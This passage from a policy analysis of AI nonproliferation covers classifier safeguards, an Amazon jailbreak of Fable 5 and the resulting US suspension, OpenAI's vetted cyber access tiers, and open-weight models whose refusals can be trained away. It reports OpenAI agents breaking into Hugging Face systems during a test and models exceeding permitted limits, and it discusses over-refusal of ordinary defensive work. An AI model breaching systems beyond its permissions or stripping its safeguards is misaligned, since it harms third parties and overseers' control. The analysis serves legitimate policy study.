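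Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets them to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so that someone who slightly evades the classifiers will usually get only those requests through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The public version therefore refuses much ordinary defensive work, such as searching code for security flaws, as well as requests to build chains of exploits.

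Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, at first without telling users. After complaints, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make these limits visible.

Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

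The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write that code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

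Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but at least one outsider agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on added ability.

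The government's caution is easier to defend than its order, since officials could not immediately know whether a small gap in the safeguards would lead to a larger one. The order was badly suited to nonproliferation because, read literally, it would have cut off a Canadian hospital while letting an American criminal keep using Fable 5. It would not have done much for denial either, since Anthropic already refused to sell to Chinese companies.

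On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the settlement inconvenienced ordinary customers.

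### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, Astra became the first model to receive that designation.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. The second is that it can invent and carry out a complete new attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

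Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had already seen some of the answers, so it also tested the model on 20 newer flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws. In assessments led by human experts, Astra escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

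OpenAI produced these results itself, and a Critical rating advertises a model's power. But the rating also delayed the release and required the company to build stronger safeguards, so OpenAI had reasons not to exaggerate.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version refuses requests for working demonstrations of an exploit. For advanced security work, OpenAI started with a small group of testers and planned to admit more customers later through Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders.

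In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that selected Daybreak customers got it first and that everyone approved for the programme's highest tier would get it over the following weeks.

OpenAI's approach was less restrictive than Anthropic's had been in April. Most customers could use nearly all of Astra immediately, and only those who wanted one kind of help had to apply. Anthropic adopted nearly the same arrangement with Fable and Mythos.

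### How tiered access works

Tiered access means giving different customers different safeguards or different models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the tiers as of August and reports how often the model in each tier completed a set of advanced cyber requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits.

| Access | Model | Intended users | Advanced requests completed |
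|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | Anyone | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen cyber requests | Approved defenders who find and fix flaws | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved researchers who write exploits and test defences | 95.0% |

Blue customers can still get help with much defensive work, including reviewing code and analysing malicious software. But removing the filters barely changed how GPT-5.6 Sol responded to the most dangerous requests, because the model itself had learned to refuse them. OpenAI had to train a separate model to give researchers what they wanted.

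An applicant for Daybreak must prove their identity, sign a legal statement and accept limits on what they may do. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that must be present at login, so a stolen password is not enough. By default, OpenAI accepts automated requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from networks it has approved. While the customer works, monitoring software compares the model's activity with what the customer has permission to do.

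Logs and the power to close accounts are necessary because refusals fail some of the time. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts, each with the same independent chance of success. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

Real attempts are not independent, since a jailbreak that has failed once will often fail again. Even so, a determined attacker will probably succeed at least once, and the developer's best chance of preventing this is to notice the earlier failures and close the account. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days by default for this reason. It admits that this causes problems with customers, and it has been developing a system that would check conversations in the customer's own storage instead.

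Identity checks are better at showing who a customer is than what they intend to do. A company testing its own defences and a criminal attacking it ask for the same exploit. An approved firm may also employ someone dishonest, or a hacker may take over a computer on its approved network. The developer can then close the account to stop further use, but it cannot recover an exploit the user has already copied.

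Publicly available models now have much of the capability that developers restrict to vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the publicly sold Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known flaws when Anthropic switched off its safeguards, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use. A criminal with an ordinary account is therefore using a model with these abilities, and only the safeguards prevent the criminal from using them. If someone found a universal jailbreak, vetting Mythos customers would offer little protection.

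Vetting users also doesn't prevent a model from exceeding its instructions. During a cyber test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no malicious user involved. OpenAI later recreated the situation with decoy targets. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. GPT-6 Cyber went outside its permitted limits in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. A tier that reduces safeguards for vetted users therefore also needs a model that can be relied on to stay within its limits, and so far the evidence that models can do this comes mainly from OpenAI.

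### Government direction and access for allies

The Fable order was the closest the American government came to licensing model releases. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. In effect, Anthropic needed officials' approval to sell the models again, but the government had published no standard for approval, and its letter did not specify the security concern. As with rented chips, it is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting.

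Washington used less formal pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Such a request is quicker to make than a regulation and easier to withdraw, but harder for competitors and customers to predict.

An executive order of 2 June had already set up a clearinghouse through which agencies share information about software flaws. After the suspension, Anthropic promised designated officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so they can test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It also promised computing capacity for government research and rapid notice of serious jailbreaks. These commitments are voluntary. Anthropic says it would prefer a law letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process, applied equally to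 every frontier developer.

Allies fared worse than they would have under the Diffusion Rule, which gave 18 of them nearly unrestricted access to chips. The June order made no exception for any ally, even though AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards and Glasswing had just expanded abroad. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners on the day the controls ended.

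The June order was a poor way to treat countries whose software Americans use. A flaw in a German industrial program can let an attacker into an American factory, so the United States benefits when the German company finds the flaw first. The order did not distinguish between delaying access for allies and banning it for adversaries. There is a reasonable argument for a short delay while American agencies test the safeguards.

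Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. This would be a significant change, because a cloud company usually knows where a customer pays from but not the nationality of each of the customer's employees. Checking nationality would also affect research, because many foreign-born employees at Anthropic needed the models for their work.

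### How much defenders have repaired

The best evidence for restricted release comes from companies repairing their own products. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, the first 50 or so partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic gave no total for the number they had fixed.

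Repairs to open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain, have been much slower. By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. They were already dealing with many worthless AI-written bug reports, and they took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, since describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that when it later reveals the details, anyone can check that it has not altered them. This partly addresses the complaint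 about secrecy, but it does not get flaws patched any faster.

That rate remains low. By 2 November, according to a public tally by Anthropic (2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 629, about one in eight. Suppose that all 629 patches came in the seven months after Glasswing began, or about 90 a month. At that pace the remaining flaws would take

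(5,087 − 629) ÷ 90 ≈ 50 months,

or a little over four years, compared with the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected before other companies caught up. The real backlog is probably smaller. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. Maintainers may decide that others are not worth fixing, and Anthropic may miss repairs that nobody announces. But the figures also leave out thousands of possible flaws that nobody has yet reviewed, and a patch protects only the people who install it.

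OpenAI's results suggest that finding flaws has become cheap. GPT-6 Cyber helped develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, the search cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw. A government or a successful criminal group could easily afford that.

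Reports differ on how many of the flaws OpenAI found have been fixed. The Vanguard USA relays a claim that the owners patched all of them, while International Business Times says OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. Anthropic's experience makes the more modest account easier to believe. Sending a patch with each finding is still an improvement, because it leaves the maintainer less to do.

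Early access to a frontier model helps most when an organisation can repair its own code quickly. Other organisations would gain more from extra people to check and install repairs than from more access to the best model. Public models can also do much of this work. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November.

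### The price of being left out

Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, at most around one in a thousand of that number. Many of the first members were among the world's largest technology companies. They got months to secure their own products with a tool that smaller competitors could not buy, and some of them also sell security services.

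Anthropic had a reason to begin with large companies, since fixing Windows or Linux protects more people than fixing a small accounting firm's software. The large companies' advantage becomes harder to justify once the makers of the most widely used programs have had time to fix them, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both since widened access. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, which has also been available through Amazon's cloud since August. Security teams can apply for Mythos 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

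OpenAI has also offered defenders $1 billion in credits, partly to help underfunded government agencies and essential services. These credits do not help a volunteer who lacks time to apply for them or deal with the results.

The restrictions also inconvenience customers whose work has nothing to do with security. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors might pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. However, safeguards can leave a model almost as capable outside the restricted subjects. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3%.

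Vetting means fewer sales and higher costs for developers. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of a Mythos-class model between April and June, then unexpectedly lost 18 days of Fable sales. OpenAI says stronger security for its research environments brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Part of this expense would have been necessary however OpenAI released its models, because a model with these abilities can do damage before it has any customers.

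The suspension probably hurt foreign customers' trust more than vetting did. A French bank that fails a security check can try to meet the requirements, but it can do nothing about an American order against all foreigners. It therefore has a reason to keep a second supplier ready, even if that supplier's model is worse. It is hard to tell how many customers have moved. The incentive would grow if Washington issued another such order.

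Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security researchers say frontier models refuse to help with too much of their work. Some add that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. This objection is strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well, because refusing to help defenders with those tasks doesn't stop attackers from doing them. Refusals still delay attackers on tasks that only Mythos or Astra can do.

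## Open-weight models

Vetting customers works only while a model stays on its developer's servers. Some of the strongest Chinese and American developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without an account and without the developer filtering or logging its use.

### Why publication is permanent

When the US government objected to Fable 5, Anthropic could switch the model off for every customer. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do this, because people in many countries have copies on private computers and can keep sharing them even if the developer deletes the original. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" when a model has dangerous abilities.

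Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the model can alter its weights to undo that training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites AISI's finding that this can be done within minutes and that the techniques meant to prevent it are still inadequate.

Open-weight models often have few safeguards to remove. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu published in June 2026, on ten tasks that involved building exploits. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused none of them, though it refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but CAISI measured how detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct.

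Gomes objects that closed models have a similar weakness. In a 2024 experiment, researchers undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own customisation service for less than 20 cents. Developers therefore have good reason to check how customers retrain their models. But OpenAI could change or close its service afterwards. The same attack worked on Llama 2, an open model, and Meta could do nothing about existing copies.

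Many honest users also want this permanence. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and no developer or foreign government can take the model away. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

### The leading open models in December 2026

Amazon (2026) published the weights of Ergo, a model for programming and office tasks, on 1 December. It compared Ergo with other leading models on DeepSWE, a common programming benchmark, and on private programming tasks from its own businesses. The table gives each model's score out of 100.

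| Model | Maker | Weights | DeepSWE | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | Open | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu (China) | Open | 69.5 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | Open | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | Open | 56.6 | 28.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 71.3 | 85.3 |
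| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 71.2 | 80.8 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro outscores both closed models, Amazon's Ergo and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, on DeepSWE, but it trails Opus 5.5 by 27 points on private tasks it cannot have seen before. Amazon chose the private tasks and ran most of the tests, so Ergo's lead over Kimi may partly reflect Amazon's choices. That would not explain Kimi's gap with Opus 5.5.

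DeepSeek and Tencent also belong on the list. Tencent released a preview of its Hy4 model openly in August and has promised the weights of the finished version, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Alibaba has moved away from openness. In August it promised to publish Qwen3.8-Max, the first of its largest models to be opened, but three months later it offered the successor, Qwen4-Max, only by subscription. A company can stop publishing new models at any time, but this doesn't affect the ones it has already released.

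### How far behind they are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025. It compared models using a single score that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which no available model was clearly better. It then averaged the time between the two dates.

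The "not clearly better" test is generous to open models. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. Epoch gives two more reasons the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers train harder for the public ones. Closed developers also do not release everything they have, so a restricted model like Mythos Preview may be missing from the comparison.

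AISI tested only cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On a simulated 32-step attack that Mythos Preview completed in April, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released in the first nine months of 2025.

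This result is narrow because it covers only two models and one field, and the longer figure rests on only a few simulated networks that no one was defending. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be somewhat closer to closed models than it found. Both open models matched closed ones from before the large jump in cyber ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, and AISI warns that its figures cannot predict how soon open models will make the same jump.

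Tests by the American government's CAISI gave fairly similar results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had about the same general ability as a closed model six months older, and about the same cyber skills as one four months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 21% on a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, while Mythos Preview scored 57%.

*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Part of that difference may come from how the models are tested. To keep their questions secret, testers usually run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which run the models badly.

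The lag seems to have grown since the summer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open model for cyber tasks, six to seven months behind in October. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* forecasts that Chinese models could fall nine months behind as Washington tightens the rules on rented chips and American companies get better at blocking distillation.

These estimates matter most for the defenders who got Mythos Preview in April. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model of the same strength would have appeared between August and November 2026. Epoch's October figure suggests that open models were reaching that level in October at the earliest. The defenders probably had a little longer than AISI's figures implied, but less than a year.

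### How a compute limit wears away

A group that cannot download a dangerous model might train one, and a government could try to prevent this by limiting how much compute anyone can use without permission. The difficulty is that better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If the requirement starts at C₀ and falls by a factor of g every year, then after t years it is

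C = C₀ ÷ gᵗ.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the requirement falls to 10²⁶ ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations after three years. If it improves sixteenfold each year, the requirement falls to 10²⁶ ÷ 4,096 ≈ 2.4 × 10²² over the same period. The table shows how long these computations would take on one server with eight H100s running at 40% of its peak speed.

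| Years from now | Operations at threefold | Time on one server | Operations at sixteenfold | Time on one server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 1,000 years | 10²⁶ | 1,000 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 330 years | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 110 years | 3.9 × 10²³ | 4 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 37 years | 2.4 × 10²² | 3 months |

After three years, a government can still enforce its limit by monitoring large data centres in the slower case, but would have to monitor individual servers in the faster one.

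The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of how well language models predict text. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses that study's finding that efficiency doubles about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year.

Comparing finished models by their benchmark scores gives much higher rates, and sixteenfold is well within the range. Two pairs of models in Epoch's data show how wide that range is. DeepSeek's V3, released 21 months after the original GPT-4, scored higher with less than a sixth of the training compute, which implies at least 2.8-fold a year. Google's small Gemma 2 9B, released a year after GPT-4's June 2023 version, came within the margin of error of its score with about a fiftieth of the compute.

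The disagreement is largely about what to count. Google trained Gemma to imitate a larger model, but the compute figure excludes the compute used for the larger model. Gemma's developers could also draw on a year of methods published by others, and benchmark scores can rise more than ability does. The high rates therefore exaggerate how quickly algorithms improve. The low rate understates it because it ignores everything developers do to a model after the first stage of training.

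Which rate is more useful depends on whom the limit is meant to stop. The slower rate is probably the better guide to what frontier training will require, because the developer with the best model has nobody better to imitate. Nonproliferation is concerned with groups trying to reach an ability that others already have. These groups can copy, so they should expect a rate closer to the faster one.

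Either way, a fixed limit soon stops working. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would drop below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in just over two years at the threefold rate, and in ten months at the sixteenfold rate. Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but it would then cover more and more developers of harmless models.

Gundlach and colleagues go further and argue that extra compute itself buys less and less. They use a standard formula for the average loss L of a well-designed model trained with C operations:

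L = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

A lower loss means better predictions, and no amount of compute gets it below 1.7. The loss is about 1.90 at 10²⁴ operations and about 1.80 at 10²⁶, so a developer with a hundred times as much compute as another gets a loss about 0.10 lower. If better algorithms make both developers' compute a hundred times as effective, their losses fall to about 1.80 and 1.75, and the gap shrinks to about 0.05.

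Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with small budgets will approach the performance of the best. They acknowledge that this may not hold for models that learn from their own attempts instead of from human text, which is how developers now train models to program and find software flaws. The growing lag in late 2026 also gives little sign of convergence. But a terrorist group only needs a model good enough to help it build a weapon, and falling compute requirements make that level easier to reach even if the gap to the best models never narrows.

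### Banning dangerous releases and banning Chinese models

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing any model with an expert virologist's skills. The ban would not affect nearly all open models, because it is based on a particular danger rather than a model's size or country of origin. It also covers a field where damage would be unusually hard for society to repair.

The ban would need to require developers to test each model before release, because released weights cannot be recalled. The test would also have to cover what the model could do after someone else removed its refusals and trained it further in biology. If Anthropic is right that distillation can transfer dangerous skills that barely appear in the copied text, a developer might not know what its model has learned. These are reasons to set the threshold with a safety margin, which makes the ban more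 burdensome but not unworkable.

American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese models since Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. An employee of a Chinese developer told Nikkei Asia that Congress might make it illegal to download and run the models, since removing them from the internet would be difficult. In October, a Department of Homeland Security order barred DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, note that the order does not make clear what happens to models that other companies have adapted from DeepSeek's models or trained on their answers.

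A government may reasonably refuse to run its own offices on a rival's software. A general ban on downloading Chinese models would do much less for security. American companies would obey it, but the criminals and foreign states most likely to misuse the models would not. The ban would also cover a Chinese model that writes advertising copy but not an American one that can write exploits.

American policy towards domestic open models is looser. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but it reportedly does not yet cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). It makes sense to start with closed models because they are more capable. But officials who find a problem in a closed model after release can still ask its developer to withdraw it, whereas reviewing an open model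 such as Ergo or Muse Spark Open could make a difference only before release.

### Why companies and governments favour open release

Giving away an expensive model can make commercial sense. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips, which spreads it much further than Moonshot could alone. According to OhmyNews, Tencent expects to earn its money from cloud services and the applications around its WeChat platform.

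Moonshot's experience suggests that American chip controls may encourage Chinese developers to publish their weights. A developer with enough chips to serve its customers itself might prefer to keep its weights private, but one with too few has more to gain from publishing them. If so, restricting China's compute undermines nonproliferation, because anyone can use the published models. The effect cannot be decisive, though, because Alibaba closed its best model under the same controls, and demand would probably have overwhelmed Moonshot even without them.

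The Chinese government has also found open models useful abroad. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua carried by Guangming Online, presents them as affordable technology for less developed countries. It says Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, more than any other country's. Downloads include experiments as well as serious use, but they show which models developers try first.

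Many governments have few alternatives to open-weight models. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, only 30 of which have AI chips in those centres. A ministry in a country without such chips can either send its data abroad or run a small open model on ordinary servers. The best argument for releases like Ergo is that if American companies publish no competitive open models, the ministry's model will probably be Chinese.

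The developer's influence is limited, and less coercive than a chip supplier's. Once a ministry has the weights, the developer cannot cut off access or raise the price, which is why the ministry wanted them. The developer's remaining influence comes from the next version and from the habits and software built around a familiar model.

Nvidia also supports open release and has signed public letters against restrictions. It has a commercial interest in this position, because customers who run their own models need chips. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, has called a world dominated by open ones "a dystopian hellscape". At the least, frontier training would be hard to fund in such a world, because companies that give away their best product have to recover the expense elsewhere. Alibaba's return to subscriptions may be an early example.

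### Using the delay to build defences

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks nonproliferation is the wrong response to most misuse. She argues that as the compute needed for a given capability falls, preventing its spread would require increasingly intrusive controls. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer", which she says society should use to prepare. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, also prefer resilience to nonproliferation. They add that restricting AI to a few companies creates single points of failure, and that defences often work better outside the model, as when an email filter blocks a fraudulent message regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it.

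AISI also describes the lag of open models behind closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. The lag is about six months, and it is unclear how much defenders can do in that time.

Defenders can do a fair amount in software, and open models help. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods within a week and a hospital cannot.

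An experiment that Epoch published in October supports Papadatos's argument. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Attackers can therefore learn about a flaw from its fix, without discovering it themselves, and exploit it against anyone who has not yet updated.

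Remedies for this include publishing a fix and sending out the update at the same time, but they require many organisations to work faster than they are used to. Anthropic's experience is not encouraging, as open-source maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws it reported to them. Large companies with their own engineers will benefit most from a six-month buffer, while a small hospital with old equipment may get almost nothing from it.

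Resilience is even harder to achieve in biology than in software, because people can't be updated the way software can, and building up vaccines, air filtration and disease monitoring takes years. Toner's argument about intrusive controls still applies, but resilience, the alternative to those controls, takes longer in biology. A ban limited to expert virology is compatible with a resilience policy for software, and Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to stockpile protective equipment while the controls last.

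Restriction and resilience also depend on each other. Restrictions that add three months to the lag help little if nobody uses the extra time, but they help a great deal if a slow industry finishes its repairs in those months. Supporters of resilience who oppose every restriction are therefore giving up some of the time their plan relies on. Restriction without better defences, meanwhile, only delays an attack that will be just as hard to withstand later.

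### When only one country holds back

What an ordinary criminal can obtain depends on the strongest model that anyone has published, so the least cautious capable developer sets the level for everyone. Suppose ten companies could each publish a model above some danger threshold, and each has an independent 90% chance of deciding against it. The chance that all ten decide against it is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

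A company is less likely to hold back a model once a competitor has published one, so companies' decisions are not really independent. But this influence begins only after the first release, which is enough by itself to make the capability available to everyone.

Judging roughly from the models available in December 2026, either the United States or China could have stopped publishing weights without much changing what the rest of the world can download. Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be available if every American company had refused to publish, and Ergo would still be available if every Chinese company had. Kimi is slightly stronger than Ergo on DeepSWE and slightly weaker on Amazon's private tasks. Gomes is right that no government can contain the spread of open models by itself.

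One country's restraint works for about as long as that country is ahead. Anthropic, for example, could have published the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026, and no government or other company could have undone it. By withholding them, it gave defenders the full length of its lead to prepare. But one country's restraint cannot keep a capability from spreading once a second country has it and is willing to publish.

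A lasting limit on open-weight models would require at least the United States and China to take part. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed that companies obtain approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert point out that open-source technology would be approved automatically, and that the proposal may be meant to stop foreign buyers from acquiring Chinese start-ups. It would therefore not prevent the release of future open-weight models like Kimi. But it would give Beijing a legal procedure that it could tighten if it came to fear that terrorists might misuse a Chinese model.

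An agreement not to publish the most dangerous models would also be easier to monitor than most arms control agreements. A secret training run is hard to detect, but either government could download a published model and test it the same day, so both would quickly know who had broken the agreement. They could not retrieve the model, so the agreement would have to depend on testing before release, with the threat of penalties to make developers take the tests seriously.

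## What the limits cost the countries that impose them

Restrictions on chips cost the most money, and economists have measured part of that cost. Restrictions on models cost less, but they usually delay the spread of a capability by only months. The table compares the six kinds of restriction from the perspective of the United States, whose government and companies impose nearly all of them.

| Restriction | Who pays | What they lose | What the country gains | How long the gain lasts | Evidence |
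|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China | Chip designers and toolmakers | Chinese sales | A rival with much less compute than it would buy | Until Chinese factories catch up, probably years | Good on lost sales, poor on how much each government caused |
| Limits on chips in third countries | Foreign data centres and their suppliers | Time, customers and goodwill | Fewer large clusters for Chinese companies to rent | Unknown | Almost none, since the rule dates from November 2026 |
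| Location checks and inspections | Chipmakers, buyers and taxpayers | Staff time and some privacy | Earlier discovery of smuggling | Until smugglers defeat the checks | Weak, with no public test against a hostile owner |
| Security against theft and copying | AI companies, researchers and honest customers | Research speed and some accounts | Safer weights and slower imitation | Months against copying, longer against theft | Mostly companies' own claims |
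| Vetted access | AI companies and excluded customers | Sales and help with legitimate work | Time to repair software | Less than a year | Good on flaws found, poor on attacks prevented |
| Limits on open weights | Developers, researchers and poorer countries | Models they can run privately | No public copy of a dangerous model | Until another developer publishes one | Good on how far open models lag, none on a ban |

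These costs are hard to add up, partly because a company's loss is not always its country's loss. If Nvidia sells a chip to Microsoft instead of Alibaba at the same price, the United States loses nothing. If Anthropic wrongly closes a student's account, the student may lose a lot, but nobody records that loss, and Anthropic loses only a small subscription. Controls on chips may therefore look more costly than controls on models only because chipmakers publish their sales.

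Location checks probably offer the most benefit relative to their drawbacks, since they can make officials willing to allow sales that they would otherwise block. A narrow ban on publishing models with an expert virologist's skills might have even fewer drawbacks, but a country acting alone could lose the benefit very quickly. The limits on rented chips are the hardest to judge because they irritate governments in Brazil and South-East Asia now, while their benefit depends on licences that BIS has yet to decide.

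### What happened to American suppliers

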